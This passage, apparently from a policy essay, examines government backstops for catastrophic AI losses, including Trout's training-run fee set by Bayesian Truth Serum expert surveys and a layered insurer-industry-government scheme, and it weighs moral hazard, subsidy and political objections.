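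The risk is greatest when a disaster reduces what an economy can produce. Suppose output falls by a fifth and the government pays people enough to keep their spending unchanged. The same spending then buys only 80% as many goods, so prices rise by about 25% and each dollar of compensation buys a fifth less. The payments still spread the loss among more people, without reducing it.

Nearly every rich country borrowed heavily in 2020, yet interest rates fell. Households were saving money they couldn't spend on travel or restaurants, and central banks were buying government debt. A disaster that destroyed power stations or corrupted bank records in many countries at once would create more competition for savings, because households and companies would want to spend theirs on repairs just when governments wanted to borrow them.

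**Shortages of goods and workers.** Some losses last until replacements can be made. Large electrical transformers often take two years or more to arrive, even in normal times. If an attack destroyed hundreds of them in several countries, a government with unlimited credit could outbid its neighbors for the next ones made, but it could not buy transformers that didn't exist. It could also face a shortage of nurses in a pandemic, or of engineers who can rebuild a corrupted payments system. Money spent before the disaster on spare equipment and manual controls could therefore help more than a much larger sum afterward.

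### Two designs for an AI backstop

A government that expects to pay anyway could set its terms in advance. In the 2024 paper on uninsurable AI risks, Trout proposes a mandatory government program that would indemnify AI developers directly, without insurers. Developers would pay a fee for each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power, adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms. A government agency would estimate the harm from each kind of disaster, and experts, including the developers, would estimate the probabilities in a survey. If they put the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from one training run at 1 in 10,000, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million.

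Developers would want to understate the risk. To encourage honesty, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which the experts also predict how other experts will answer. Each answer earns an information score of

ln (share of experts who gave the answer ÷ average share that experts predicted)

where the average is a geometric one. Suppose 30% of experts choose "1 in 1,000" when they had predicted that 15% would. That answer scores 0.69. An answer that 40% choose, when experts had predicted 50%, scores −0.22. People who sincerely hold a view tend to expect more agreement than others do, so an honest answer has the best chance of proving more common than predicted. Trout would also leave a developer's own answers out when setting its fee, and would fine developers that colluded.

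The method rewards honest answers, but these can still be inaccurate. If most experts overlook the same danger, the fee will be too low even if they all answer honestly. Very rare disasters may never happen often enough to reveal the error. A wrong fee could still be better than none, because it would at least give developers a reason to reduce the risks that experts can see.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research through a matching formula that favors projects with many contributors. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If four developers each gave $1 million, the government would add $12 million, for a total of $16 million. If one developer gave the whole $4 million, the government would add nothing.

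Trout and colleagues (2026) prefer layers like those of the nuclear scheme, with private insurers paying first, the AI industry next and the government last. If insurers covered $2 billion and a developers' mutual covered $12 billion, the government would pay the remaining $86 billion of a $100 billion loss. In return, the government could require security measures, demand more openness and charge premiums. It could also give insurers summaries of classified tests of AI models, with results that no private company could produce. Private insurers might then sell more cover, because they would know the most they could lose.

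### Objections to a backstop

A backstop can make developers less careful. Suppose a safety measure costs $50 million and cuts the chance of a $100 billion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It saves society an expected $100 million, so it is worth buying. But if the developer and its private insurers bear only the first $14 billion of losses, the measure saves them an expected $14 million, and they have no financial reason to pay for it.

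How much this matters depends on what the developer could have paid without a backstop. A startup with $14 billion in assets already has the same weak incentive, because bankruptcy would wipe out whatever it owed beyond that. Alphabet or Microsoft could pay the whole $100 billion, so the backstop would remove a real reason for them to be careful. The objection is therefore strongest against covering the richest developers, which also need the cover least.

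A fee that reflected the risk could solve the problem. In the example, the measure reduces the government's expected loss by $86 million, so an accurate fee would fall by that amount and the developer would buy the measure. But governments have a poor record of charging such fees. Trout notes that the fees for nuclear plants depended on their power output, which gave operators no reason to run them more safely. Cutler and Zeckhauser describe how US savings banks paid the same rate for government insurance however risky they were, which encouraged failing banks to gamble. They suggest setting the price by selling private investors a small share of the government's risk. If investors charged $10 million to take on $100 million of possible losses, the government would charge insurers the same 10%. For AI, investors might charge many times the expected loss, as Warren Buffett did when he sold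 California earthquake reinsurance at roughly ten times its estimated actuarial cost.

Taxpayers might also subsidize AI companies' profits. The terrorism program has cost taxpayers nothing in claims so far, while insurers, excluding captives, have earned about $64 billion in terrorism premiums since 2003. But the government's promise to pay has a cost even in years without claims. If the Treasury had a 1% chance each year of paying $50 billion that it never recovered, the expected cost would be $500 million a year, and insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. Trout and colleagues call the program a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has weakened incentives to take care. They contrast it with the nuclear scheme, whose fees have earned the government a modest profit.

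The best reply from supporters of a formal government backstop is that taxpayers are already exposed. No government can credibly promise to ignore millions of victims or let essential industries collapse, so companies can expect a rescue without having paid for one. A formal backstop would at least collect fees and impose conditions. This argument is convincing for disasters in which a government would certainly step in. It is less convincing for losses that the government might otherwise have left with shareholders, because a formal promise would give away money that taxpayers could have kept.

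Politics may be the biggest obstacle. Governments usually create these schemes after private cover has collapsed, as the United States and Britain did for terrorism. A bill that seemed to protect AI companies from the cost of their mistakes would be especially hard to pass, given the public hostility to AI that Trout and colleagues mention. Even for cyberattacks, which officials have studied for years, the U.S. Treasury used its June 2026 report to call only for further evaluation of catastrophic risk.

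The nuclear scheme is the main exception. Congress passed it before any serious accident at a US commercial plant, because companies would not build reactors without a limit on their liability. AI developers have gone ahead without such protection, so Congress has less reason to hurry unless developers start losing customers because of AI exclusions.
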